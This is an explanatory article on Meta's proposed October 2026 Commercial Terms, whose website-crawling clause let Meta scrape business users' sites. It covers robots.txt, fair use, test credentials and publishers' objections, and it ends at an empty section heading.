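# Meta's 2026 Commercial Terms and the dispute over scraping publishers' websites

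## Business accounts, web crawlers and Meta's terms before October 2026

Meta's 2026 Commercial Terms are a proposed contract between Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and Threads, and the businesses that use those services. Meta published the text in October 2026 and planned to apply it from 30 October. A new paragraph would have let the company send automated programs to its business users' websites and use what they collected. In the first version, the stated purpose was to train Meta's products. News publishers objected that this amounted to a free licence to their journalism, and politicians, courts and regulators in several countries took up the matter. On 5 November Meta paused the change indefinitely, as Tameez reported in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026), and its existing terms stayed in effect.

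Neither half of the arrangement was wholly new to publishers. They already had contracts with Meta, and Meta's programs already visited their websites.

### Business accounts and news publishers

A business account is any account, Page or channel on a Meta service that its owner uses for business purposes. (A Page is an organisation's public profile on Facebook; a channel on WhatsApp is a feed that followers can read but not reply to.) Heaton (2026), in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*, lists the activities that count as business use: running ads or marketing messages, selling or listing products, developing apps, managing a Page, managing a group for business purposes, and using Ads Manager, Meta's tool for buying ads, or Business Suite, its dashboard for companies. These count "regardless of the entity type", so a bakery that posts its opening hours on a Page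 is a business user even if it never buys an ad. Heaton took the definition from the October 2026 draft, but Rijo (2026), in *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*, found that the draft otherwise repeated most of the 2024 contract word for word, so the earlier definition was probably much the same.

Almost all news publishers have business accounts, according to Rijo. Readers and reporters can share a newspaper's links from their personal profiles, but the newspaper needs a business account to post under its own name, run a WhatsApp channel or advertise subscriptions on Instagram.

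In January 2025 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, reported that visits to news sites from Facebook had fallen 67% in two years, based on data from the analytics firm Chartbeat. This does not necessarily make it easier for publishers to leave Meta, because the figure covers only readers who arrive by clicking on links. A newspaper that finds its subscribers through paid ads on Instagram still needs its account, however few of those readers there are. Heaton, who advises small firms, judged that for most of them the customers lost by leaving Meta would outweigh the value of the content on their websites, but made an exception for businesses whose website is the product. A newspaper fits both descriptions, because it could lose customers by leaving and its website is its product.

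Meta needs the publishers less. In August 2023, it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically. It starts with a list of addresses and requests each page from the website's server, as a browser does. It copies or indexes the page, adds the page's links to its list, and returns later to check for changes. Scraping means extracting the content of a page, such as the text of an article without the surrounding menus and adverts. A crawler normally sends a short label, called the user-agent string, with each request, and the site's owner can find that label in the server's logs.

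Website owners give crawlers instructions through robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it formally in 2022. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it should leave alone. These two lines ask Meta's AI-training crawler to stay away from an entire site:

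```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /
```

Kubicki points out in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026) that a site with no rule for that crawler is open to it by default. This favours the company that crawls, and a publisher has to know a crawler's name to refuse it.

A robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers can ignore, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. To enforce a refusal, a site owner has to set the server to reject requests from certain user agents or network addresses, or put the pages behind a login or a paywall. Crawlers can evade a user-agent block by sending a false user-agent string. Meta's developer page describes network addresses as the more secure way for a site to recognise the company's link-preview crawler.

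An entry in robots.txt controls which crawler may fetch which pages, but not what the company does with a page once it has a copy. A publisher cannot use it to allow indexing of an article but forbid training on it, unless the company uses a separate crawler for each purpose and does not use pages collected for one purpose for another. How much control robots.txt gives a publisher over Meta therefore depends on how Meta divides the work among its crawlers. Meta's developer page lists five crawlers, which it calls its "most common" ones.

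| Crawler | Purpose, according to Meta | Exceptions to robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Collects the title, description and thumbnail image of a page that someone shares on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger | May bypass it for security or integrity checks, such as a search for malware |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Improves advertising and other business-related products and services | None stated |
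| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetches individual links at a user's request; supports work on AI agents that navigate websites | May bypass it |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improves the search results of Meta AI, the company's assistant | None stated |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Gathers material for "training foundation AI models or improving products by indexing content directly" | None stated |

Heaton warns that a site that blocks FacebookExternalHit loses the title and picture on its links. For a newspaper, that would remove most of the reason to post them. Meta tells site owners that allowing Meta-WebIndexer helps it cite and link to them in its assistant's answers. Blocking Meta-ExternalAgent has no comparable drawback, and a publisher can block it while allowing the other four. But Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent for both indexing and training, so a site that allows it in for indexing has to accept training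 as well.

Meta says that Meta-ExternalFetcher may bypass robots.txt because a user has asked for the page. This reasoning has some merit, since browsers do not consult robots.txt either. But Meta also lists "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities" among the functions that the crawler supports, so some development of AI products relies on a crawler that may bypass robots.txt.

Fortune (2024) reported, after checking archived versions of Meta's developer page, that Meta added the training crawler to the page in late July 2024 and made no other public announcement. A spokesperson told the magazine that Meta, "like other companies", trained its generative models on content publicly available online, and that it had just updated its guidance on how publishers could exclude their sites. Meta therefore openly gathered web pages for AI training for two years before the new terms, and publishers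 could ask it to stop with two lines of text.

### The contracts in force

In October 2026, Meta set out to revise its Commercial Terms, Self-Serve Ad Terms, Product Catalog Terms and Ad Creative Generative AI Terms. The differences between these four contracts determine which publishers had already given Meta some permission to crawl their websites.

The Commercial Terms cover all business use of Meta's services. The version in force dates from 6 March 2024 and has no crawling clause. Rijo reports that the four sentences of its first section, "Licences", deal only with content that a business shares, posts or uploads "on or in connection with" Meta's products. The business has to secure the rights that Meta needs "to display, distribute and deliver your content within the Meta Products". For example, a newspaper that posts a photograph and a two-line summary on its Page, with a link to the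 full article, has to clear the rights for the photograph and the summary. The licence does not extend to the article, which stays on the newspaper's own site.

Where the Commercial Terms conflict with Meta's general terms of service, the Commercial Terms "will govern" business use, according to an extract of the contract reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that records the terms of online platforms. A permission added to the Commercial Terms would bind every business user, whether or not they advertise, and the general terms could not override it.

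The Self-Serve Ad Terms bind fewer businesses but allow more. They apply whenever an advertiser uses Ads Manager or a similar tool to create, submit or deliver ads, according to Rijo's *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (2026). The version in force dates from 22 August 2025 and lets Meta crawl advertisers' domains and URLs. An advertising company has an ordinary reason to want this, because the page an ad links to may sell something the company's rules forbid.

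The permission goes further than such checks. In *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, Southern (2026) writes that the ad terms still in force allow Meta to crawl advertisers' sites "including for training". Kubicki's summary of the same contract mentions the crawling but not the training. Southern's account deserves more weight because Kubicki was condensing a comparison of the old and new texts in Search Engine Journal, the trade publication Southern writes for. In an earlier article, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (2026), Southern accordingly presents the October proposal as widening rights that advertisers had already granted.

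If Southern is right, publishers that bought ads through Ads Manager before October 2026 had already agreed to let Meta crawl their websites and train on what it collected, and that permission continued after the pause in November. Publishers that only had a Page had not agreed to this.

The remaining two contracts add little. The Ad Creative Generative AI Terms of 2024 govern AI tools that produce ad text and images. They let Meta crawl URLs that an advertiser supplies, but only for use "in connection with your ads", and they do not mention training, according to Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*, a post on a blog for company founders. The Product Catalog Terms cover the lists of goods that shops upload to Meta. The same post cites Stephen Beale, editor of the website The Steampunk Explorer and an early critic of the new terms, who found no mention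 of crawling in the catalog terms.

### Fair use and paid licences

Whether Meta needs permission to train on published text is contested in American law. A company that copies without permission can plead fair use, which courts judge by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, calls the results of this defence in AI cases "mixed".

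Two federal judges in San Francisco accepted the fair use defence within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made fair use of books when it trained on them, but that the defence did not cover the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. The ruling bound only those authors. Chhabria wrote that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works, and that these authors lost for lack of meaningful evidence of that harm. He also ruled against the interests of anyone hoping to sell to AI companies by refusing to count lost licence fees for training as market harm,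 since that would assume the right in dispute.

Heer also links to a report of a ruling from the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit that training on copyrighted material was not fair use. That court had taken up the appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a judge in Delaware had rejected the defence in February 2025. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to build a search tool that competed with it. An appeals court carries more authority than a trial judge, but the Third Circuit's rulings bind the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, not those of California, where the authors sued Meta. Fair use is also harder to defend for a direct competitor of the copied work than for a general-purpose chatbot. A news publisher suing Meta could still use the competition argument if it could show that readers were getting their news from the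 chatbot instead of its website.

Heer suggested that the new terms might insulate Meta from an adverse ruling on fair use. This is a guess about Meta's motive, but a contractual permission can have that effect, because a company with a licence does not have to win the fair use argument.

Companies usually obtain such permission by paying for it, and Meta has done so. In October 2024 it signed a multi-year agreement with the news agency Reuters to use its reporting in Meta AI's answers. In December 2025 it announced agreements with a larger group of publishers, including CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, People Inc. and USA Today, so that the assistant could answer questions about current events and link to their articles. These deals are more about supplying fresh news to a chatbot than training a model, but the same articles can be used for both. Kubicki notes that Google has been running a pilot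 that pays publishers for content in its AI features.

This trade gave publishers a financial reason to read Meta's terms closely. Legal experts warned that a blanket permission to scrape could undermine lucrative licensing deals, according to Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026). A publisher has little to sell to a buyer that already has the right to take its articles for free.

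## The crawling clause that Nieman Lab reported on 15 October

Meta posted the new terms on a preview page and told businesses about them in a notice of "updated terms", which Mean CEO assumed most readers had clicked past. Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a publication of Harvard's Nieman Foundation for Journalism, were the first journalists to report on the text. On 15 October they wrote that from the end of the month Meta could collect content from websites "associated with" business accounts, including those of news publishers. The trade magazine Editor and Publisher reprinted the article the next day as *Meta’s new commercial terms will allow the scraping of news sites*. The terms also applied to Nieman Lab because it has a Meta business account.

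Deck and Tameez had asked three lawyers to review the text: Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property attorney at Loevy & Loevy; James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell; and Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. According to a passage that Heer quotes, the lawyers thought Meta could use the wording to argue that it may scrape news sites and train its AI products on the results, which is a more cautious claim than the headline makes. The clause never mentions AI, as Ars Technica pointed out in a report excerpted by Slashdot. Readers inferred it from the word "train" and the references to crawling.

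Meta declined to answer Nieman Lab's list of questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026). A spokesperson instead said by email that Meta had gathered crawling language from several sets of terms into one place, that it would not change how it crawls publishers, and that site owners could still use robots.txt. He also said that Meta had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt. Meta would not say whether it might get past paywalls with test credentials, which are login details that the clause allowed it to create.

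"Consolidation" fairly describes the change for advertisers, whose contract already allowed crawling, but the permission was new for a newspaper that only had a Page. The assurance about robots.txt concerned Meta's practice and plans, which Meta had not put into the contract.

### What the first version allowed

The crawling clause consists of two long sentences in section 1 of the draft, the first about collecting material and the second about using it. Meta had renamed the section from "Licences" to "Licences and rights you provide Meta". Rijo reproduced both sentences from the British edition. According to Kubicki, Meta planned to add the same permission to its new Self-Serve Ad Terms.

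**Tools.** The business authorises Meta and anyone working for it to use automated programs, including "web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers and user agents". These are only examples, so the permission extends beyond the five crawlers on Meta's developer page and includes those of contractors. This weakens robots.txt as a safeguard, because a contractor's unfamiliar crawler would not be covered unless the publisher had blocked every crawler it had not expressly allowed.

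The clause covers domains, pages and URLs "associated with your products or services", and "any content available through them". Meta did not define "associated". Rijo suggests that a retailer could read the phrase as covering only its product pages, while a publisher, whose product is journalism, could read it as covering its entire site. For a newspaper, "any content" would include photographs, videos and readers' comments as well as articles.

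The clause also covers pages "made available through your or users' use of Meta Company Products and services". This wording does not require the business to own the page. Suppose a customer posts a link to a newspaper article in a comment on a bakery's Facebook Page. On a literal reading of the clause, the bakery has authorised Meta to crawl the article. The bakery has no power to do so, and Rijo found no explanation in the documents of how a business could grant permission for a site it does not run. A court might well limit the phrase to sites that the business controls. The phrase would still matter to publishers, because once readers had shared links to a publisher's pages, the publisher could not easily argue that those pages had nothing to do with its business account.

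The clause lets Meta "periodically pull updates" from the sites and does not limit how often. Repeat visits matter more for news than for most other content. A single copy of a newspaper's archive could help train a model, but a chatbot that answers questions about current events needs a steady supply of new articles. Meta was already paying Reuters, CNN and others for such a supply.

Meta may use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" Meta Company Products, its defined term for its whole range of services. Nieman Lab found that Meta's terms of service list "AI at Meta" among these products, so the clause covers AI without naming it. Training an AI model means adjusting it by exposing it to large amounts of content. Grimmelmann read the sentence as permission to train AI on anything on a publisher's site, and perhaps to use some of the material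 in products that compete with the publisher. The word "provide" supports the second part, since a chatbot that draws on an article to answer a question is using it to provide a service.

The clause can also be read more narrowly. Its list of uses ends with products, services and features "provided under these Commercial Terms" or under Meta's supplemental ones. Grammatically, those words could qualify either the whole list or only "services and features". If they qualify the whole list, Meta could use the content only for what it supplies to businesses, which might exclude its consumer chatbot. Otherwise, Meta could use it for everything it makes. Meta deleted the word "train" within two days of the Nieman Lab report.

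The first draft also changed the terms for material that businesses post on Meta's own services. A business would confirm that it held the rights for Meta to "create derivative works" from its posts, and Meta could use the posts to develop and improve its products. Rijo's quotations from this passage do not include the word "train", so the first draft gave Meta more explicit permission to train on a newspaper's website than on its Facebook posts.

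### Test credentials and paywalls

The clause allows Meta to create test credentials to "access" and "collect" content, and does not limit their use to testing. Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that the wording would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" to reach articles behind a registration wall, which asks readers to open a free account. Meta may have had something more like routine testing in mind, since developers often create dummy accounts to check that a login page or an online checkout works.

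A paywall is harder to pass with a made-up account because the site also requires payment. But many newspapers give registered readers a few free articles a month or a trial subscription, and a company that can create accounts at will could use these offers repeatedly. It could also buy a subscription and collect articles through it. Meta's refusal to answer the question about paywalls left publishers with only the wording of the clause to go by, though it does not show that Meta intended any of this.

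Two US laws restrict getting past a login without permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone to bypass the access controls on a copyrighted work without the copyright owner's authority, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. The crawling clause begins "You authorise us", so a publisher that had accepted it would find it harder to show that Meta had gained access without permission.

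A publisher could still rely on its own terms of use, which often forbid automated copying and which every new account holder must accept. Meta and the publisher would then have two contradictory contracts, and a court would have to decide which prevailed.

### Acceptance by continued use

Under section 7, a business would accept the new terms by continuing to use Meta's products for commercial purposes after the start date, without signing anything or ticking a box. A business that disagreed should "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". A newspaper would therefore grant the licence if an employee posted a link to its Page on 30 October. Heer saw no way to opt out except by deleting the account.

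Meta's March 2024 terms already treated continued business use after notice of an update as agreement, according to ConductAtlas, and many other online companies have similar clauses. This time Meta was using this routine procedure to obtain rights over websites it did not host. Critics objected that the update would bind every business client, even those that opposed it, and that Meta would pay nothing for the material, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report.

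Topic called the clause "a remarkable provision to bury in [the] terms of service". He was not sure a court would enforce it, but advised publishers to assume one would. American courts generally ask whether a customer had reasonable notice of a new term and then acted in a way that showed agreement. In 2007 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had only posted on its website. Meta's notice puts it in a better position than that company, although a publisher could argue that a general announcement of "updated terms" gave no hint of a licence to its journalism. Courts can also strike out grossly one-sided terms, especially if the weaker party had no chance to negotiate.

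Sobel compared the arrangement to tying, the antitrust term for refusing to sell one product unless the customer also takes another. Tying can be illegal if the company has enough power over the market for the first product. Here a publisher that wanted a business account would also have to let Meta crawl its website. The comparison is inexact, because publishers would have to give something away, while customers in a typical tying case have to buy a second product. But the pressure in both cases comes from market power, since a publisher that could easily do without Facebook and Instagram would have no reason to accept.

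Leaving later would not have been a full remedy. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group of more than 2,000 American publishers, argued in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that the harm would be practically impossible to undo once Meta had built the content into its products. This is largely right for training, because a company can delete its copy of an article but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it without retraining the model.

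### What a licence changes

In an American copyright case, the publisher has to prove that it owns an article and that Meta copied it. If Meta has a valid licence that covers the copying, the claim fails and the court doesn't have to consider fair use, a defence that Meta would have to prove and might not be able to.

The licence also weakens a publisher's position in court. When both sides agree that a licence exists but dispute its scope, American courts generally expect the copyright owner to prove that the copying went beyond it. That would be difficult when the licence lets a company use "any content" to "develop" and "improve" its products. An owner who has licensed a use can usually sue only for breach of contract, and so cannot claim the statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each registered work wilfully infringed. A newspaper that publishes thousands of articles a year would therefore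 give up a strong bargaining position.

Ars Technica observed that the terms could give Meta sweeping permissions whichever way the courts ruled in the news organisations' dispute with OpenAI. If the courts decided that training on news is not fair use, Meta's rivals would have to buy licences or stop training on it, while Meta would already have a free licence from every publisher with a business account.

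If the courts decide that training on articles is fair use, Meta will not need a licence to train, but it will still need access to the articles. Fair use is a defence for copying and does not oblige a publisher to open its site to crawlers. According to Ars Technica, news organisations feared that Meta might then change its stance and rely on the contract to override robots.txt. According to Mean CEO, 19% of top websites block Meta's training crawler. A block is evidence that the owner refuses permission, but Meta could reply that the owner had granted it in a contract.

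This conflict is sharper under EU law. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, if they have lawful access and the owner has not appropriately reserved its rights. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable, and many publishers use robots.txt to make it. A publisher that reserved its rights in robots.txt but gave them away in the Commercial Terms would have contradicted itself, and Meta would have an obvious interest in relying on the contract.

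The three experts also told Nieman Lab that any training would still depend on unsettled questions of fair use, according to Bot Mutiny. A licence would nonetheless be valuable to Meta, which would have to fall back on fair use if a court refused to enforce the clause. Even a doubtful licence would help, because a publisher considering a lawsuit would have to defeat the contract before it could argue about copyright, and might settle for less.

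The clause also created uncertainty for publishers that Meta already paid. The News/Media Alliance complained that Meta had not confirmed that the new terms would leave existing agreements intact. A paid licence normally limits how the buyer may use the articles, and those limits would have little effect if a second contract allowed Meta to take the same articles for broader purposes.

### Work that a publisher does not own

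A publisher can license only the rights it holds, and a typical news page contains work owned by several parties. In the United States, an employer normally owns the articles its staff write. A news agency keeps the copyright in the reports it supplies, and a subscribing newspaper may publish them but usually cannot license them to others. Freelance photographers own their pictures unless they have signed the rights away. Readers generally own their comments, subject to whatever licence the site's terms give the publisher.

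In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the *Times* and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyright. The publishers had bought articles for their print editions, then licensed them to electronic databases without the freelancers' consent. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that has bought a photograph to illustrate an article cannot authorise Meta to train an image model on that photograph unless its contract with the photographer allows it.

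The photographer could therefore sue Meta despite the clause. Meta's belief that the newspaper owned the rights would not be a defense, because copyright infringement does not require bad intent, although good faith can reduce the damages. Meta would have to rely on fair use, as it would have without the new terms.

But Meta might be able to pass the cost on. Section 6a of the draft requires a business to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, which means covering Meta's losses if someone else sues. The News/Media Alliance took this to include claims over content Meta would collect from publishers' websites, and wrote that Meta was forcing publishers to make "an impossible warranty". On that reading, if the photographer won, the newspaper would have to reimburse Meta even though the licence had earned the newspaper nothing.

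The Alliance opposes the terms, and its reading of section 6a is open to question. The promise to hold the necessary rights, as Rijo quotes it, concerns content that a business posts on Meta's services. A publisher could argue that it made no promise about the rest of its website, and that Meta should bear the risk of what its own crawlers copy. Meta could answer that the publisher had authorised it to take "any content" from the website.

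To avoid the risk, a publisher would have had to check its contracts with agencies and freelancers, then either renegotiate them or keep the work they covered away from Meta's crawlers. It had fifteen days to do so between the Nieman Lab report and the planned start date.

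## The removal of the word "train" and Meta's defence of the terms

On 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab's report, Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, called reports that the terms would let Meta scrape news sites "false", according to Rijo. The draft on Meta's preview page still contained the word "train". That afternoon Meta posted a version without it. (Bot Mutiny, relying on The Verge, dates the change to Saturday 17 October, but Nieman Lab was following the text closely and placed it on Friday afternoon.)

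Meta deleted "train" from the list of permitted uses and limited the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products", as Tameez reported. Meta kept the permission to collect the content, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*.

| | First version | Version of 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta may collect | "any content available through" the websites | Unchanged |
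| How it may collect it | Automated software and "test credentials" | Unchanged |
| What it may do with it | "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" products | The same list without "train" |
| Which products | "Meta Company Products, services and features provided under these Commercial Terms" | "advertising and business products" |
| Promise to obey robots.txt | None | None |

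The new limit on products probably restricted Meta more than the deletion of the word "train", which got the headlines. Under the first version, Meta could have argued that it was free to use a newspaper's articles to answer questions in Meta AI. It would struggle to argue that under the revised version, which limits the use to "advertising and business products".

### Meta's explanation

Stone wrote on X that the update was meant to let Meta "pull accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites". Meta would use the information when recommending ads and other content on its services, according to the Associated Press report reprinted by the Free Speech Center. If a shoe shop advertises boots on Instagram and then raises the price on its website, the ad will show the old price unless Meta visits the page again. This would explain why the clause lets Meta "periodically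 pull updates". Test credentials also have an ordinary use, since an online shop may show its delivery charges only to logged-in customers.

Pachal (2026) reports in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents* that Meta also said the crawling language came from folding its Ad Creative Generative AI Terms into the main contract. Pachal, who writes about AI and the media, infers that tools that build ads for a business need to read its website.

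The same reasoning applies to business AI agents, programs that answer customers' messages on a company's behalf. If someone asks a furniture shop whether a sofa comes in green and can arrive by Friday, the agent needs the current product page, stock and delivery policy, since a month-old copy might be out of date. An agent that takes orders or books appointments also has to use the site's forms, and its developers would want a dummy customer account to test it. An agent working for a newspaper might need its subscription prices, cancellation rules and advertising rates, so Meta could have a harmless reason to crawl even a publisher's website.

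Meta next argued that little would change, telling the Associated Press that the update applied only to its ads and business products and that it was not changing how it used crawlers. Its earlier practices and legal position partly support this. Meta had been gathering public web pages for AI training since at least 2024, and its advertising contract already allowed it to crawl advertisers' sites. It had also defended its training as fair use, which requires no permission. Pachal doubts that Meta would use a routine update to quietly reverse its position on the most important legal question between AI companies and the media. He thinks the motive was "likely more mundane".

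Finally, Meta said that publishers could still refuse crawling. *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta's updated crawling terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Press Gazette, a British trade publication, "This is not about scraping news sites," and added that the update did not override preferences that site owners had expressed in robots.txt. On this account, a newspaper could keep its Facebook Page and block Meta's crawlers with a few lines in robots.txt.

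This explanation of why Meta wrote the clause is believable. Meta also removed the word "train" within a day, which a company that mainly wanted training rights would probably not have done. But a contract can permit far more than its drafters intended, and Meta could change its plans after publishers had accepted the terms.

### What the revised wording still allowed

The revised clause covered "any content", which includes a newspaper's investigations and photographs as well as product data such as its subscription prices. Meta could have limited the clause to the information it needed, such as prices, descriptions and availability, or excluded news articles. Stone's explanation also went beyond advertising, since he mentioned "content recommendations". Choosing which posts appear in someone's feed is not obviously part of an advertising or business product.

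The merger of contracts also does not explain why the clause was so broad. The Ad Creative Generative AI Terms covered only URLs that an advertiser supplied, while the October clause covered every domain associated with a business's products or services, whether or not the business advertised. Even a newspaper that had never used Meta's ad tools would have granted the permission, which Meta said came from a contract for users of those tools.

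Meta did not define "advertising and business products". The phrase most naturally means the tools Meta supplies to businesses, such as Ads Manager and customer service agents. It could also include the systems that decide which ads people see, and Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Many of these products are AI systems, so limiting the clause to them did not exclude AI.

The limit would be especially weak if Meta used one model for several products. Suppose it trained a general language model on newspaper articles, then built both an ad-writing tool and a consumer chatbot on that model. Meta could say it had used the articles to develop the ad-writing tool, but the chatbot would also benefit because both products would share what the model had learned. To prevent this, the contract would have to restrict the training itself or require a separate model for business tools.

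On 17 October, Nieman Lab reported in a follow-up article that legal experts still saw broad scraping rights in the revised terms. Matt Topic, one of the three lawyers it had consulted for its first report, thought Meta could argue that scraped material would help it develop its business products. "I think 'develop' is broad enough to include 'train'," he said, in a remark Abu-Fadel quotes. He is right in ordinary usage, because training is one of the main steps in developing an AI system.

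A publisher could reasonably reply that the first version listed "develop" and "train" separately, which suggests that they meant different things, and that Meta removed only "train" after publishers had complained about AI training. American courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that drafted it. Meta could answer that the publisher accepted only the final text and that an abandoned draft doesn't count. Topic's reading is therefore an argument that Meta could make but might lose. An express ban on training would have settled the matter.

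The experts also thought the revised terms could supersede robots.txt, according to a summary by Deck and Tameez quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). The revision kept the clause in which publishers give Meta permission to crawl, so Meta could still cite that permission if a publisher tried to block its crawler.

Meta denied in emails to journalists and posts on X that the update would have this effect. Heer was scornful of relying on the company's "tweeted word". The statements have some value, since a publisher could quote them in court if Meta later ignored its robots.txt file, and regulators can act against companies that mislead the public. But a sentence in the contract would have been much better. Norwegian publishers later demanded that Meta commit in the terms to respecting their reservations against scraping.

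The revision also did not address James Grimmelmann's objection that Meta could use test credentials to sign up as a fake reader. Meta could have limited such accounts to testing, but did not. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping*, still quoted the phrase about test credentials two days after the change. Pachal, who accepts much of Meta's explanation, called this kind of wording "tough to explain away".

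### Refusing through robots.txt

Blueprint for Free Speech's *Meta ups the stakes in its game of chicken* described the terms as having "no opt-out", while Meta pointed to robots.txt as the way to refuse. A publisher could use robots.txt to ask Meta's crawlers to stay away, but to keep its business account it still had to grant the permission in the clause and rely on Meta not to use it.

Even as a practical measure, robots.txt works only if the publisher blocks the right crawler. The revised clause was about advertising and business products, and Meta uses almost the same words to describe Meta-ExternalAds, which is separate from its training crawler. *What is meta-externalads?*, a page by the crawler-tracking company Dark Visitors, reported that 1% of top websites blocked Meta-ExternalAds as of 7 July 2026. Mean CEO quoted a figure of 19% for the training crawler. The two counts may not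 cover exactly the same sites, but the gap is large. Most publishers that had blocked the training crawler had apparently not blocked the ads crawler, and before October they had little reason to.

A publisher can easily correct this by adding a rule for meta-externalads, but would find it harder to check whether Meta was complying. Anyone can fake a crawler's name, so the publisher has to compare each visitor's network address with Meta's range. PPC Land's *meta externalagent* notes that this method works but puts small publishers at a disadvantage if they lack the software to analyse their server logs. A local newspaper might see a suspicious visit but be unable to prove that it came from Meta. It would have even less chance of identifying a contractor's crawler, which the clause also allowed.

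Meta's answer is also weak on AI agents. If a customer asks an agent a question and the agent opens a web page to answer it, Meta could treat this as a user's request, and Meta-ExternalFetcher may already bypass robots.txt for such requests. Business agents are one of the better reasons for Meta to have wanted the clause, but they are also the use against which robots.txt protects publishers least.

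Another plausible objection is that a publisher cannot block the ads crawler without disrupting its own advertising. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* explains that the company relies mainly on automated tools to review ads and business assets, and a review can include the page an ad leads to. If those tools could not open a newspaper's subscription page, Meta might reject the ad or know too little about it to choose a suitable audience.

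However, there is no good public evidence that a robots.txt rule against Meta-ExternalAds causes these problems. Ad reviews may use other programs, and Meta allows its link-preview crawler to bypass robots.txt for security and integrity checks. A publisher that configures its server to reject every request from Meta's network faces a greater risk, because this would block the ads crawler, link previews and any automated review.

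A publisher can also block only part of its site. It could close the folders that contain its articles and leave the subscription page open to the ads crawler. A newspaper that advertises only its subscriptions may therefore not have to choose between protecting its journalism and running ads. Partial blocking would not suit a newspaper that pays to promote individual articles on Facebook, because Meta would need to check those articles.

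### The terms applied to a local newspaper

A hypothetical local newspaper has a Facebook Page and a paywall. Readers with a free account can read three articles a month, and only subscribers can read the rest. The paper's robots.txt file blocks Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, but no other crawlers. The paper has just published an investigation into the town council's finances and posted the headline, a photograph and a short summary on its Page.

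Under the 2024 Commercial Terms, the paper has given Meta a licence to display and distribute that post, but no rights over the full investigation. Meta may still train a model on the post. According to the Associated Press, it can already train AI on regular users' public posts, and posts on a public Page are probably no better protected. Meta's crawlers can also visit the open parts of the website, as anyone's can. If Meta copied the investigation to train a model, the paper could sue for copyright infringement, and Meta would have to rely on fair use. If Meta got past the paywall without permission, the paper might have a second claim.

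Now suppose that the paper buys ads for its subscriptions through Ads Manager. It has accepted the Self-Serve Ad Terms of August 2025, which let Meta crawl its domain and, according to Southern, train on what it finds. Meta could therefore argue that it had a licence for the investigation before anyone knew about the October terms. The paper's robots.txt request that the training crawler stay away would still be strong evidence that it did not want its work used for training, but the paper would have to explain why it had agreed to the opposite in a contract. It would be in a better position on the paywall, because permission to crawl a domain does not clearly include permission to get past a paywall.

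Under the first October version, the paper's continued use of its Page would have authorised Meta to collect any content from the site, create test credentials and train its products on the results, even if the paper never bought an ad. Meta could have opened a free account, read three articles and then opened another account. It could also have argued that the permission covered a chatbot that summarised the investigation for people who might otherwise have subscribed. The robots.txt block would have worked only as long as Meta chose to respect it.

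Under the revised version, Meta could have collected the same material in the same way. It could clearly have used the paper's subscription prices in an ad or in a customer service agent's answers, but it probably could not have used the investigation in its consumer chatbot. It is less clear whether Meta could have trained an ad-writing model on the investigation and called this developing a business product, which was the use that concerned Topic. The paper's robots.txt rule would not have covered the ads crawler, so Meta could have collected the open pages for that purpose without ignoring any request.

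The revision might even have been an improvement for a paper that advertised, provided Meta also deleted "train" from its new ad terms. If Southern is right, the ad terms in force expressly allow training, which the revised clause did not. A paper with only a Page would have gained nothing comparable, because it would have gone from granting no rights over its website to granting broad ones.

### Pachal and the missing rules for AI agents

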